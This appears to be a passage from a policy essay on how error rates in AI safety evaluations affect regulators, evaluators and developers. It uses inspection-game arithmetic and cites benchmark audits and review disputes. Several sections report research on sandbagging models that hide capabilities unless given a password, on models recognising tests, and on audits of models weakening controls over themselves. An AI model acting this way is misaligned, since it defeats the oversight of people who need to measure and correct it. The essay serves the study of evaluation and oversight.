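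The result is worse if the evaluator can choose the cut-off. The evaluator earns as much from a wrong flag as from a right one, so it will lower the cut-off until it flags every developer. Developers then pay the same penalty whether or not they are careful, so they all become careless.

The evaluator's pay should therefore depend on whether someone with no share in that pay confirms the result. A second laboratory could try to reproduce it, or a panel could hear the developer's reply. If this check is always right, the evaluator earns nothing by flagging careful developers, and carelessness settles at 1.25%, as before.

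A check that makes a few mistakes can still stop the evaluator from profiting by inspecting careful developers. With a bounty of 200, these inspections are profitable only if the check confirms more than 10% of the evaluator's false flags. With a bounty of 1,000, the limit is 2%, so larger bounties need a more reliable check.

It may seem natural to fine the evaluator when somebody overturns its flag. But a fine of 200 would put the evaluator in the same position as a regulator that suffers from false alarms, and carelessness would rise to

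(2 + 0.1 × 200) / (0.8 × 200 + 0.1 × 200) = 12.2%.

If the check is reliable, withholding the bounty is enough. A fine makes more sense for an evaluator that invents evidence than for one that makes an honest mistake.

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) considers how a government might pay private regulators that oversee AI companies. One option is a bounty for each unsafe company a regulator catches. Another, called vigilant incentives, is to pay every regulator and take the money back if the government discovers wrongdoing at a company the regulator was responsible for. An advantage of vigilant incentives is that regulators still get paid when companies behave well. But they punish a regulator only for missing a violation, so a cautious regulator could protect its income by flagging any company it had the slightest doubt about, and someone would still have to check those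 flags.

### Leaving a voluntary scheme

Errors can also discourage people from taking part in useful activities at all, a point Rizzolli and Stanca credit to Kaplow and Shavell. This is a particular danger for AI evaluation because most of it depends on the developer's consent.

Suppose developers can join a scheme that inspects their models and gives them a seal of approval worth V = 15. The rules require care that costs c = 10, so a careful member gains 5 before any false positives. The scheme inspects each model with probability q. A penalty F has to be large enough to stop members from cheating, but small enough that careful developers still want to join:

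c / (q(t − f)) ≤ F ≤ (V − c) / (qf).

If the scheme inspects half of all models and the false positive rate f is 0.1, any penalty between 29 and 100 stops cheating and keeps careful developers in the scheme. If f is 0.4, no penalty does both, because it has to be at least 50 to stop cheating and at most 25 to keep careful developers in.

Suppose the scheme with the noisier test sets a penalty of 30 anyway. A careful member pays 10 for care and expects to lose 6 to false positives, so it expects a net loss of 1 and leaves. A careless member expects to pay 12 in penalties and keep 3, so it stays. The scheme would then give its seal only to careless developers.

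Inspecting more or fewer models would not help, because q affects both limits in the same proportion. A workable penalty exists only if

f ≤ t(V − c) / V,

which is about 27% here. The scheme can tolerate a noisier test if the seal is worth more or if being careful costs less. It could also pay every member a fixed sum to make up for the risk of a false positive. This would not weaken deterrence, since careful and careless members would receive the same amount.

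The value of the seal may depend on how many developers join. Customers might ignore a seal that only two small companies have, and a company loses less by being careful if its rivals have to be careful too. Suppose the seal is worth 25 if the whole industry joins and proportionally less if only part does. A careful developer that expects to lose 1.4 to false positives will join once the scheme covers 46% of the industry. If it expects to lose 5, it will wait until coverage reaches 60%. False positives therefore make a voluntary scheme harder to start, and once it is running, a few departures can make it unattractive to the remaining members.

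If the law requires inspections, developers cannot opt out so easily, but they can still release fewer models or release them in countries without that requirement.

### Staking money on the evidence

A regulator can also use developers' freedom to opt out by offering terms that appeal only to those with good models. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) propose that developers stake their own money on their models' test results. A developer pays an entry fee C and chooses a licence from a menu. The licence sets how much the developer can earn, up to a maximum R, based on how its model performs in the regulator's tests.

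The menu has to meet two conditions, which Singh and colleagues call obedience and feasibility. Obedience means that a developer whose model breaks the rules cannot expect to recover its fee from any licence. Feasibility means that a developer whose model follows the rules can expect to earn more than its fee from at least one licence. If both hold, developers whose models follow the rules enter and the rest stay out, even though the regulator cannot tell them apart beforehand.

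The simplest licence lets a developer earn R = 100 if its model passes a test and nothing if it fails. With t = 0.8 and f = 0.1, a bad model passes 20% of the time and a good one 90% of the time, so the licence is worth 20 to a developer with a bad model and 90 to one with a good model. A fee of 30 would keep the bad models out. A developer with a good model would lose its 30 one time in ten, but would still gain 60 on average. (Singh and colleagues call it a false positive when a bad model passes, which is a false negative in the terms used here.)

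An ordinary test with a small fee does not have this effect. If the fee were only 5, a developer could submit one bad model after another and expect to earn 20 from each. The regulator would still fail 80% of them, but the rest would reach the market.

In a more elaborate version, the stake grows or shrinks with each piece of evidence. Suppose the standard is that a model must handle more than 90% of test requests safely. A developer stakes 15 and chooses how much of it to risk on each request. At one setting, the stake grows by 5% each time the model handles a request safely and shrinks by 45% each time it fails. These odds are fair for a model that is safe 90% of the time. If the model fails once in 50 requests, the 15 becomes about 90. If it fails ten times, about 0.3 is left. One unlucky failure therefore does not decide the result, because a good developer loses only part of its stake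 and can win it back on later requests.

Singh and colleagues prove that a menu meeting both conditions exists only if, roughly, every random mixture of models that break the rule also breaks it. Suppose a rule requires error rates below 10% on both biology and cybersecurity requests. One model has error rates of 16% on biology and 2% on cybersecurity, and another has the reverse. Both break the rule, but a developer that sends each request to one of the two at random has an error rate of 9% on each subject and passes.

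The regulator cannot exclude this mixture without also excluding an honest developer whose single model has a 9% error rate on both, because the evidence looks the same. For example, requiring the two error rates to add up to less than 10% would exclude the mixture and the honest developer. This is a problem for AI regulation because safety standards are often checklists, and a checklist that fails a model for missing any one item usually has this flaw.

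Singh and colleagues tried a licence of this kind on two image classifiers that had to tell land birds from waterbirds. One had learned to rely on the background, so it tended to misclassify waterbirds standing on land. The other was better at such cases. With a fee of 15 and a maximum of 250, the better classifier's licence grew to the maximum, while the other classifier's licence never earned back the fee.

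This would be much harder for frontier models. If a successful release would earn a developer 10,000, and 20% of bad models pass the test, the fee has to be at least 2,000. A small company might not have the money, and a risk-averse one might not want to bet it even on a good model. A better test would help, since the fee could fall to 200 if only 2% of bad models passed.

The scheme also relies on developers knowing how good their models are. An overly optimistic developer would pay the fee and enter with a bad model. It would probably lose money, but the licence limits only what it can earn, so the model could still harm other people in the meantime.

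### When false positives do little harm

False positives matter much less if delay costs the developer little. If a delay costs 10 instead of 50, the noisy test that the developer refused to run is now worth 7.6 and costs 5.95, including the cost of needless delays, so the developer runs it. Even a test that flagged a quarter of safe models would be worth running. Delay is likely to cost little if evaluators test a model months before its planned release, because the developer can then investigate a flag without changing the schedule.

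A quick second test also helps. Suppose a retest costs 1, including the wait, and the developer runs it only after a flag. The retest confirms 95% of correct flags and clears 90% of false ones. Together the two tests catch 76% of dangerous models and flag 1% of safe ones. With a delay cost of 50, the tests are worth 5.7 to the developer and cost it 5.61, so it is barely willing to run them.

The second test has to be able to make different mistakes from the first. If an automated grader flagged a safe model because it misclassified ordinary chemistry as weapons research, running it again would probably produce the same flag.

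The first consequence of a flag can also be mild. Avenhaus analyses inspections of nuclear and chemical facilities in which each side loses a fixed amount from a false alarm, the inspector establishes that it was false, and inspections continue as before. An AI regulator could respond to a first flag with a short hold, from which the developer loses 5, and impose the penalty of 100 only if a retest confirms the problem. With the same two tests, a careful developer would expect to lose 1.5 instead of 10 if inspected, while a careless one would still expect to lose 80. The regulator would then need to inspect only 12.7% of models to keep developers careful, almost as few as with a test that never flagged a careful developer.

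Running a second test works best before release, when a short hold keeps the model away from anyone who might misuse it. If a model is already public and a test suggests that it can help someone make a biological weapon, waiting a week for a second test could do far more harm than wrongly suspending a safe model.

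## How often AI safety evaluations are wrong

The examples so far used invented rates, such as t = 0.8 and f = 0.1. Real rates are hard to measure. Evaluators need models they know to be dangerous to measure t and models they know to be safe to measure f, but nobody knows which kind a new frontier model is.

No developer or evaluator appears to have published a false positive rate for a dangerous-capability test of a frontier model, or for an alignment audit, which looks for signs of behavior the developer did not intend. Good evidence does exist about how tests go wrong, including audits of two benchmarks and small experiments with models that researchers deliberately altered.

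### Where the errors come from

| Source of error | Example | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 requests gives none in a test of 500 | Either error, but mostly false negatives when the harm is rare |
| Grading error | An automatic grader rejects a correct answer or accepts an incomplete one | In a test of a dangerous skill, false negatives if it rejects correct answers and false positives if it accepts bad ones |
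| Measuring the wrong thing | A biology quiz stands in for the ability to help someone in a laboratory | Either error |
| Weak elicitation | Testers use poor prompts or run out of time, so they fail to bring out what the model can do | False negatives |
| Tuning to the test | The developer trains the model on tasks like those in the test | False positives if a high score means danger, false negatives if it means safety |

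A high score means danger on a test of hacking skill but safety on a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests. A developer that trains a model for the refusal test may therefore hide a real problem.

Refusal tests can also measure the wrong thing. In November 2026 Anthropic published advice on designing safety evaluations, which Ryan describes in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on refusals but fail a user in crisis. Anthropic also warns that a model may respond well to a first message and badly by the fifth, so it would pass a test made up of single questions. The choice between multiple-choice and open questions can also change the result.

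### Correct solutions that failed the test

The best measurements of grading error come from coding benchmarks. These benchmarks test capability, but OpenAI uses such results in decisions under its safety framework.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems. The model reads a description of a problem and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% of the audited problems had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details that the description did not specify, such as the name of a function, and so rejected many correct solutions. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description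 did not mention.

The error rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower than 59.4%, because OpenAI chose problems that o3 often failed, and bad tests should be more common among those. But 59.4% of the 138 problems is 82, or 16% of the full set. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so bad tests could explain much of the remaining 19.1%.

The benchmark also had a flaw that raised scores. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks, so each must have seen that material in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. A score can therefore be affected by errors in both directions, and these need not cancel out.

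OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. Of these, a researcher working with AI agents judged 200 to be broken, and software engineers judged 249 to be broken. They differed most over tests that let incomplete solutions pass, which the engineers found in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%. OpenAI now estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. The true share could be higher, because the 445 tasks the filter passed did not get the same close review.

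### How many clean trials are enough

Even with perfect grading, a test may be too short to catch a rare harm. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how long a test has to be.

Suppose a model is either unacceptable, giving harmful responses at a rate p, or acceptable, giving them at half that rate. A regulator thinks the two are equally likely. Releasing an unacceptable model would cost 100 times as much as needlessly delaying an acceptable one, so the regulator should allow the release only if the odds that the model is unacceptable are 1 to 100 or lower. In general, the evidence has to multiply the odds by no more than

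τ = 1 / (cost ratio × prior odds),

which is 1 / (100 × 1) = 0.01 here.

A clean trial is one in which the model does nothing harmful. Each clean trial multiplies the odds by (1 − p) / (1 − p/2), because an unacceptable model is slightly less likely to produce one. If p is 1%, this factor is 0.99 / 0.995, so one clean trial lowers the odds by only half a percent. The number of clean trials needed is

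ln τ / ln[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)].

| Harm rate of an unacceptable model | Clean trials needed | Chance that an unacceptable model gives no harmful response in 520 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 915 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,204 | 59.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,097 | 94.9% |

When the harm is ten times rarer, each clean trial provides about a tenth as much evidence, so the regulator needs about ten times as many trials. The last column uses 520 trials because that is the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. The largest of the eight suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 questions.

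The number of trials needed depends much more on the harm rate than on the prior odds or how bad each mistake would be. If an unsafe release were 1,000 times as bad as a delay, the number would rise only from 915 to 1,372. If the regulator initially gave the model a 10% chance of being unacceptable instead of 50%, it would need 478 trials. People who disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be may therefore still roughly agree on the size of the test, if they agree on how rare the harmful behaviour is.

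These figures assume that the trials are independent, which they often aren't. Benchmarks tend to include many variants of the same request, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. If each request has 25 variants and the correlation between their results is 0.1, 520 prompts contain about as much information as 153 independent ones. The alignment audits in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also repeat similar trials, with 16 scenarios run 20 times each. In each scenario, the model has an opportunity to weaken a control over itself. With the same correlation, the 320 audits would be equivalent to about 110 independent ones, and fewer after excluding those in which the model seemed to recognise the test. One of the reported rates came entirely from a single scenario, so the real correlation may be higher.

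The test requests also have to resemble those that people will make. Kaur compared prompts from two benchmarks against 9,089 requests from real users and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real requests. This finding is weak evidence about attackers' requests, which may look more like the benchmarks.

Skilled testers can get much more evidence from each attempt. If a red team would succeed against an unacceptable model with probability t and against an acceptable one with probability f, each failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is unacceptable by (1 − t) / (1 − f). With t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the factor is one ninth, and three failed campaigns are enough for the regulator in the example. If f were 0.85 instead, the regulator would need twelve. Readers can't calculate this factor if a developer reports only how often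 its red team succeeds against unacceptable models.

In this calculation, a campaign counts as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred messages, because each message depends on the replies to earlier ones. Evaluators also have to know t, which they can estimate by trying the same methods on a model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur writes that developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the capability.

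### Running many tests

Evaluators usually run many tests on a model, which adds to the number of false positives. Suppose each of 20 independent tests flags a safe model 2% of the time. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%.

Suppose also that 5 models in 100 are dangerous, each in one area, and that the test for that area catches the danger 80% of the time. Out of 100 models, the tests would flag about 4 dangerous ones and 32 safe ones, so only 12% of the flagged models would be dangerous.

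The evaluator could act only when at least two tests flag a model. This would reduce the false positive rate to 6%, but also the detection rate from 86% to 27%, because a model that is dangerous in only one area will usually set off only one test. The evaluator could instead make each test stricter, but bringing the overall false positive rate back down to 2% would require a false positive rate of about 0.1% on each test, and a cut-off that strict would miss more of the dangerous models. Retesting the flagged models is usually better, as long as the second test's errors differ from the first's.

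Real tests are rarely independent. If all 20 use the same AI grader and it misreads a model's style, they may all flag the same safe model. Fewer safe models then receive a flag than if the tests were independent, but each flagged model receives several, which can look like strong evidence that it is unsafe.

### What audit games have measured

Researchers can measure both kinds of error if they make the models themselves. In an audit game, one team secretly alters some models and another has to work out what it did. *AuditBench* (2026) describes a 2025 game in which three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective. With only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for t runs from 19% to 99%. The estimate also depends on the choice of model. Models that confess when asked are trivial to catch, so results from them would overstate t.

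Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, also tested for false positives in detecting sandbagging, which means hiding a capability during a test. At the UK AI Security Institute, a red team trained two models to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. It gave three other models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that did not affect their scores. A blue team then had 160 person-hours to find the sandbagging models without retraining any model.

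The blue team caught one of the two sandbagging models, which were deliberately underperforming, but also flagged all three benign models. Taken literally, these results give a detection rate (t) of 50% and a false-positive rate (f) of 100%. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the team found the sandbagger it had missed but still misjudged three of the five models.

These numbers can't be applied to other audits. Taylor and colleagues warn that one blue team and ten models, including five from a practice round, are too few to estimate error rates. The red team also designed the benign models to look suspicious, which an ordinary developer has no reason to do. The game does show that competent auditors with a combined month of working time can be wrong about most of the models they audit.

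The most useful result is a possible remedy for weak elicitation. Prompting was unreliable, but training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. This training sometimes improved the benign models too, so an improvement does not prove that a model was hiding anything. An evaluator that only wants to know what a model can do does not need that proof, and can train every model this way before testing without accusing anyone of sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues caution that a password-locked model may be easier to restore than one that underperforms without being trained to.

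### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with the evidence

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, partly because the results of its alignment assessment suggested that severe hidden misalignment was unlikely. Anthropic acknowledged that its models might recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR staff members Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

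A reviewer can consistently accept an audit's conclusion and reject the evidence for it. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 5% chance that a model is seriously misaligned, and the audit flags 5% of aligned models. If the audit catches 90% of misaligned models, a pass lowers the probability of misalignment to 0.6%. If it catches only 30%, a pass lowers the probability to 3.7%. In the second case, a reviewer who calls the risk low is relying almost entirely on what they believed before the audit.

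The detection rate had been in dispute for months. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. In May, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the risks from automated research but found that the evidence presented was not enough to establish it.

The October review was fairly brief. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and the conclusions did not change. The evaluators had much more non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which followed in November. They again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early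 warning threshold. Readers who checked only whether METR agreed with the overall rating would have missed the most important findings of both reviews.

### Keeping the test unpredictable

A developer that knows which tasks an evaluator will use has a reason to train for those and neglect the rest. In *Strategic Evaluation* (2026), Truong, Wang and colleagues from Stanford and Harvard ask how an evaluator can prevent this if it knows only some of the tasks that matter.

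In their theory, the evaluator announces how it will choose and score the tasks, the developer trains its model, and the evaluator then runs the test. If the evaluator announces a fixed set of tasks, the developer gains nothing by improving the model at anything else. If the evaluator will draw one task at random from a secret set, the developer prepares the model for every task it thinks might be in the set.

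A secret test can give a developer reason to improve its model on tasks the evaluator has never thought of. For example, a developer may know that its model gives dangerous medical advice in Swahili. If the test is published and entirely in English, fixing this will not raise the model's score. If the test is secret and the developer thinks it might include Swahili, the developer has some reason to fix the problem, even if the test has no Swahili questions. Secrecy works best when the developer is well informed and thinks the evaluator is too.

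A score based on one random task is very noisy, however. Drawing k tasks reduces the variance to about 1/k of what it was, but it also reveals k tasks to the developer in every round. As the developer learns what the evaluator tends to ask, it goes back to training for the test. After n rounds with N possible tasks, the upper limit on the resulting loss to society is proportional to

kn / (kn + N).

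With 400 possible tasks, this limit reaches 9% of its maximum after ten rounds of 4 tasks each, and 44% after ten rounds of 32.

Keeping the number of tasks small only delays the problem. To solve it, the evaluator has to learn what its test leaves out, for instance from incident reports, and add tasks to fill the gaps. Truong and colleagues simulated this with data from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of general knowledge and reasoning, and an evaluator that knew about only four of eight skills. When the evaluator never corrected its test, the developer's training kept drifting further from what mattered. When it shifted 10% or 20% of the test towards a newly discovered gap in each round, the drift grew at first and then shrank. An evaluator that corrects its test faster can also reveal more tasks.

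According to Truong and colleagues, many benchmarks are in the worst position because their tasks are all public and seldom updated. But adding new tasks is slow, and HELM, a well-known collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. OpenAI could examine the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified because they were public. An evaluator with a secret test would need to let someone else check its grading.

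### Whether such tests can bear consequences

Kaur accepts criticisms like these but rejects the conclusion some critics draw from them, that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. If that were true, nobody should lose a release or pay a fine because of one. A clean result on a few hundred well-chosen prompts is good evidence about a harm that occurs once in 100 requests. For a harm that occurs once in 100,000, even 100,000 clean trials would not satisfy the regulator in the example, and a developer should not present a clean benchmark as proof of safety.

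Finding a dangerous capability can be much stronger evidence than a pass. Suppose a tester gets a model to produce working instructions for a weapon. If the tester would always get this result from a capable model and would mistakenly report it for 2% of incapable ones, the finding multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 50, which raises a 5% probability to 72%. Holding back a model on this evidence makes sense, even though passing the same test would not justify releasing it.

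A weak test can also make developers more careful, because deterrence depends on the difference between t, the share of careless developers the test catches, and f, the share of careful developers it wrongly flags. With the savings and penalty from the inspection game, a test that caught 30% of careless developers and flagged 5% of careful ones would still keep developers careful if the regulator could commit to inspecting 40% of models. A test that performed like the blue team in its first attempt would do harm, because careful developers would be more likely than careless ones to pay the penalty.

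Some evidence suggests that imperfect tests already affect what companies do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the company put strong biological safeguards on its models partly because of worrying results in trials measuring how much the models help people with biology. In a reply to a critic, reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he adds that keeping false negatives very low in these filters means accepting significant false positives, and that competitors use this to win customers. He was defending his company's record, but the filters do have a commercial cost.

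How much error is tolerable in an evaluation depends on what happens after it flags something. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. The first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents but missed some transcripts in which the model had internet access. Anthropic discovered the gap while assembling records to share with METR, and the missed transcripts contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The scan for internet access worked well for choosing transcripts to review, but it would have been absurd to impose a penalty for each of the 9.2 million flags.

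## Whether a regulator will act on a doubtful result

A regulator that has hired an evaluator to keep inspecting still has to decide what to do when the evaluator flags someone. If the regulator would rather drop the matter at that point, it has a second commitment problem, because flags don't deter anyone unless they lead to consequences.

Suppose 5% of developers are careless, and an inspection flags 80% of careless developers and 10% of careful ones. A flagged developer then has only about a 30% chance of being careless. Flags become less reliable as fewer developers are careless, and if the threat of a penalty makes every developer careful, every flag is false.

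### The argument, step by step

1. A regulator announces that it will penalise every flagged developer, and it inspects enough models to make carelessness a bad bet.
2. Developers believe the announcement, so they are all careful.
3. The test still flags one in ten of the developers it inspects, and the regulator knows that all of them were careful.
4. A penalty cannot change what a developer has already done. It harms a careful company and costs the regulator 20 in appeals and bad publicity.
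5. The regulator therefore prefers to forgive.
6. Developers foresee this and expect no penalty, so they stop being careful, which contradicts step 2.

A regulator that decides case by case gains 50 by acting on a correct flag and loses 20 by acting on a false one, so it acts only if a flag has at least a 20/70 = 28.6% chance of being right. A flag has exactly that chance when 4.8% of developers are careless. The share of careless developers settles at this level, where the regulator is indifferent between acting on a flag and dropping it.

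Hiring an evaluator to inspect 15% of models would not change this. Over 100 models, the combined loss from harm, inspections and false alarms would be 268, compared with 60 if the regulator could also commit to acting on flags.

Step 4 can be disputed, because even a careful developer can produce a dangerous model. Delaying the release of a flagged model may prevent harm, but fining its developer does not, so a regulator should find it easier to carry out a threat of delay than a threat of a fine.

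Step 5 leaves out the effect on later models. Forgiving a false flag saves the regulator 20, but if developers find out and stop believing its threats, it loses about 2.1 on every later model. It would therefore rather act if it cares about at least the next ten models. A food inspector may visit ten restaurants in a week, but leading AI developers release far fewer major models. The political trouble from holding one back could also be much worse for a regulator than a loss of 20. And if flags are secret, developers may not find out that the regulator forgave one.

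### Price wars in a cartel where nobody cheats

Economists have studied a similar problem in cartels. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) considers firms that agree to limit their output to keep the price high. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others produce, so a low price could mean either that someone is overproducing or that demand is weak.

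The firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the price falls below it, they all compete as usual for a fixed time and then return to the agreement. A firm that overproduces earns more now but makes a period of competition more likely, and the agreement holds if the firm's expected loss from that added risk is at least as large as its gain.

In equilibrium, every firm knows that no firm overproduces and that weak demand causes every price war. The firms still fight these wars because, if they ignored low prices whenever they were sure nobody had cheated, overproducing would carry no risk and they would all start doing it.

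In one of Green and Porter's examples, a price war begins with probability 2.5% in any normal week and lasts ten weeks. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s. Suppose a firm earns 10 in a normal week and 6 in a week of price war, so its long-run average is 9.2. Compared with that average, a price war costs it 3.2 a week for ten weeks, or 32. Suppose also that overproducing would earn it an extra 1 this week but raise the chance of a price war to 7.5%. The extra 5 percentage points of risk would cost it 1.6 on average, so a patient firm sticks to the agreement.

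A cartel can follow through on a doubtful signal more easily than a regulator can. Once a price war has begun, each firm does best by competing because the others are competing. When a test wrongly flags a model, a regulator would rather forgive the result regardless of what developers are doing at the time, and only its concern for later cases can stop it. But a regulator can copy the cartel's rule and base its response on a public signal rather than on anyone's opinion about who is guilty.

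### Making a flag easier to act on

Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 models, 50 of them dangerous, with the same detection and false positive rates. The table compares some possible responses to a flag. The second test has the rates used earlier. For the appeal, suppose that 80% of developers with safe models win and 20% of those with dangerous models do.

| Response to a flag | Dangerous models released | Safe models held back |
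|---|---|---|
| Forgive every flag | 50 | 0 |
| Act on every flag | 10 | 95 |
| Act only if a second test agrees | 12 | 10 |
| Act unless the developer wins an appeal | 18 | 19 |

A regulator that acted only when a model was more likely than not to be dangerous would ignore every flag from the first test, since each has only a 30% chance of being right. It would therefore release all 50 dangerous models.

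**Automatic but mild consequences.** A regulator may find it easier to impose a small penalty than a large one. If the regulator inspects every model, a penalty of 15 is enough to keep developers careful, because being careful costs 10 and reduces the expected penalty by 10.5. Careful developers expect to pay 1.5 each, the same as with a penalty of 100 and inspections of 15% of models. But inspecting all 100 models costs 200 instead of 30. And if the consequence is a short hold that expires automatically, all 40 flagged dangerous models still reach the public, a few weeks late.

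A mild penalty may also tempt the regulator to flag more developers. *Green Porter model and APS1986* (yyasuda, 2010) quotes a later result from cartel theory that punishing a wider range of signals more mildly is generally inefficient, because the wider range separates good behaviour from bad less well. Suppose a stricter cut-off catches only 50% of careless developers but flags 1% of careful ones. If penalties and inspections are just sufficient for deterrence, a careful developer expects to lose 0.2 per model to false flags instead of 1.4. But if the regulator uses the same cut-off to decide which models to hold back, 25 dangerous models get through instead of 10.

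Automatic responses can also cause losses greater than the harm they prevent. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) simulates an AI system whose failure rate jumps from 2% to 20% halfway through 2,000 tasks. A monitor detects the change and hands the remaining tasks to a fallback, such as human staff, which reduces the average number of failures from 220 to 41. But if each handover causes a loss equal to 0.3 failures, the total loss rises from 220 to 324. A regulator that counted only failures would favor the switch however large the loss from handovers was.

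If a second, independent test also flags a model, the probability that the model is dangerous rises from 30% to 80%, but requiring both flags means that two more dangerous models are released. With the second test, only 0.5% of developers have to be careless for the regulator to be willing to act, instead of 4.8%. The commitment problem becomes much smaller but remains, because if every developer were careful, even a model flagged by both tests would be safe.

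In the table, allowing the developer to appeal on evidence leads to the release of eight more dangerous models than acting on every flag. An appeal does worse than the second test because the developer chooses what evidence to present and knows more about the model than the people who judge it. The regulator can reduce the developer's advantage by accepting only evidence that the evaluator can reproduce, and by keeping the model on hold until the appeal is over.

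Compensating developers for wrongful delays does not itself cause the release of dangerous models, but its effect on carelessness depends on who pays. If the regulator pays 50 from its own budget for every false flag, it becomes so reluctant to act that carelessness rises to 15%. If a separate fund pays, and this reduces the regulator's own loss from a false flag from 20 to 5, carelessness falls to 1.2%. Someone also has to establish that the flag was false, which may take months of observing the model in use.

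A board with fixed terms and its own funding would not bear the political cost of a false flag, so it might lose only 2 from one, and carelessness would settle at 0.5%. Such a board would miss fewer dangers but have little reason to avoid false alarms. If it lowered the cut-off until the test caught 90% of dangerous models and flagged 30% of safe ones, it would release 5 dangerous models and hold back 285 safe ones. The lower cut-off would also weaken deterrence, which depends on the difference between the two rates. The board's threats would be credible only if politicians could not overrule it whenever a decision was unpopular.

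### Retesting until the model passes

A second test works because the regulator decides in advance how to combine the two results. It would be very different to let a developer repeat the test as often as it liked and submit the best result. If the test flags a dangerous model 80% of the time, the chance that the model passes at least once in five independent tries is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%.

With ten tries the chance is 89%.

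Suppose a model is initially thought to have a 5% chance of being dangerous, and it fails a safety test four times before passing on the fifth attempt. Someone who saw only the pass would lower that probability to 1.2%, while someone who saw all five results would raise it to 98%. The regulator therefore needs a record of every attempt.

Some repeated tests are legitimate because the developer has fixed the problem since the last test. But an outsider who sees only the final result cannot tell whether the developer fixed the problem or got lucky. It helps if the developer has to say what it changed, and if the evaluator uses new questions each time.

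An error budget is a more formal solution. It limits the mistakes that a regulator will accept across all of a developer's attempts, and not just in one test. deVadoss considers an AI system that loses its certificate and applies again, perhaps many times. Each application carries some risk of a false certificate, given to a system that fails too often. (In the terms used here, that is a false negative.) With a budget of 5%, the regulator could use any of these schedules:

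- **Halving** allows a 2.5% risk of a false certificate on the first application, 1.25% on the second, and so on. However many times the system applies, the risks never add up to more than 5%.
- **Fixed reset** allows a 5% risk every time. It puts no limit on the total, so a bad system that keeps applying will almost certainly get a certificate eventually.
- **Alpha-investing**, a method from statistics, gives the applicant an account. Each application puts part of the balance at risk. A certificate adds to the balance and a failure reduces it, so an applicant that keeps failing runs out. The method limits the expected number of false certificates relative to all certificates, but not the chance of ever issuing a false one.

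deVadoss compares them in a simulation of 24 successive applications. On each, the system has a 70% chance of being acceptable, with a failure rate of 2%. Otherwise its failure rate is 5%, exactly at the limit, and it should not get a certificate. Each audit consists of 400 trials.

| Schedule | Chance of at least one false certificate | Acceptable systems certified |
|---|---|---|
| Halving | 1% | 21% |
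| Fixed reset | 23% | 94% |
| Alpha-investing | 34% | 92% |

Halving is safe, but the test soon becomes impossible to pass. An acceptable system averages 8 failures in 400 trials. It is allowed up to 11 on the first application but only 2 by the fifteenth.

Alpha-investing did slightly worse than fixed reset on both measures in the table, but it offers a guarantee that still holds when applicants are much worse than these. If nearly every applicant were unacceptable, fixed reset would keep giving each one the same chance, and most certificates could be false, whereas alpha-investing would exhaust the applicants' accounts.

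All of this evidence is synthetic, since deVadoss evaluated no language model or deployed system. Halving seems better where one false certificate could lead to a catastrophe, and alpha-investing seems better where rare mistakes are tolerable. Either schedule needs a single budget for the whole company, because a developer could otherwise split one product into several and get a new budget for each.

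### What developers have done with doubtful results

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, although it had not determined whether the model needed them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards, which were meant to make it harder to steal the model's weights or to get its help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Xataka On's *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail*, Jared Kaplan told TIME that the company was not claiming to know that the model was risky but could not rule it out.

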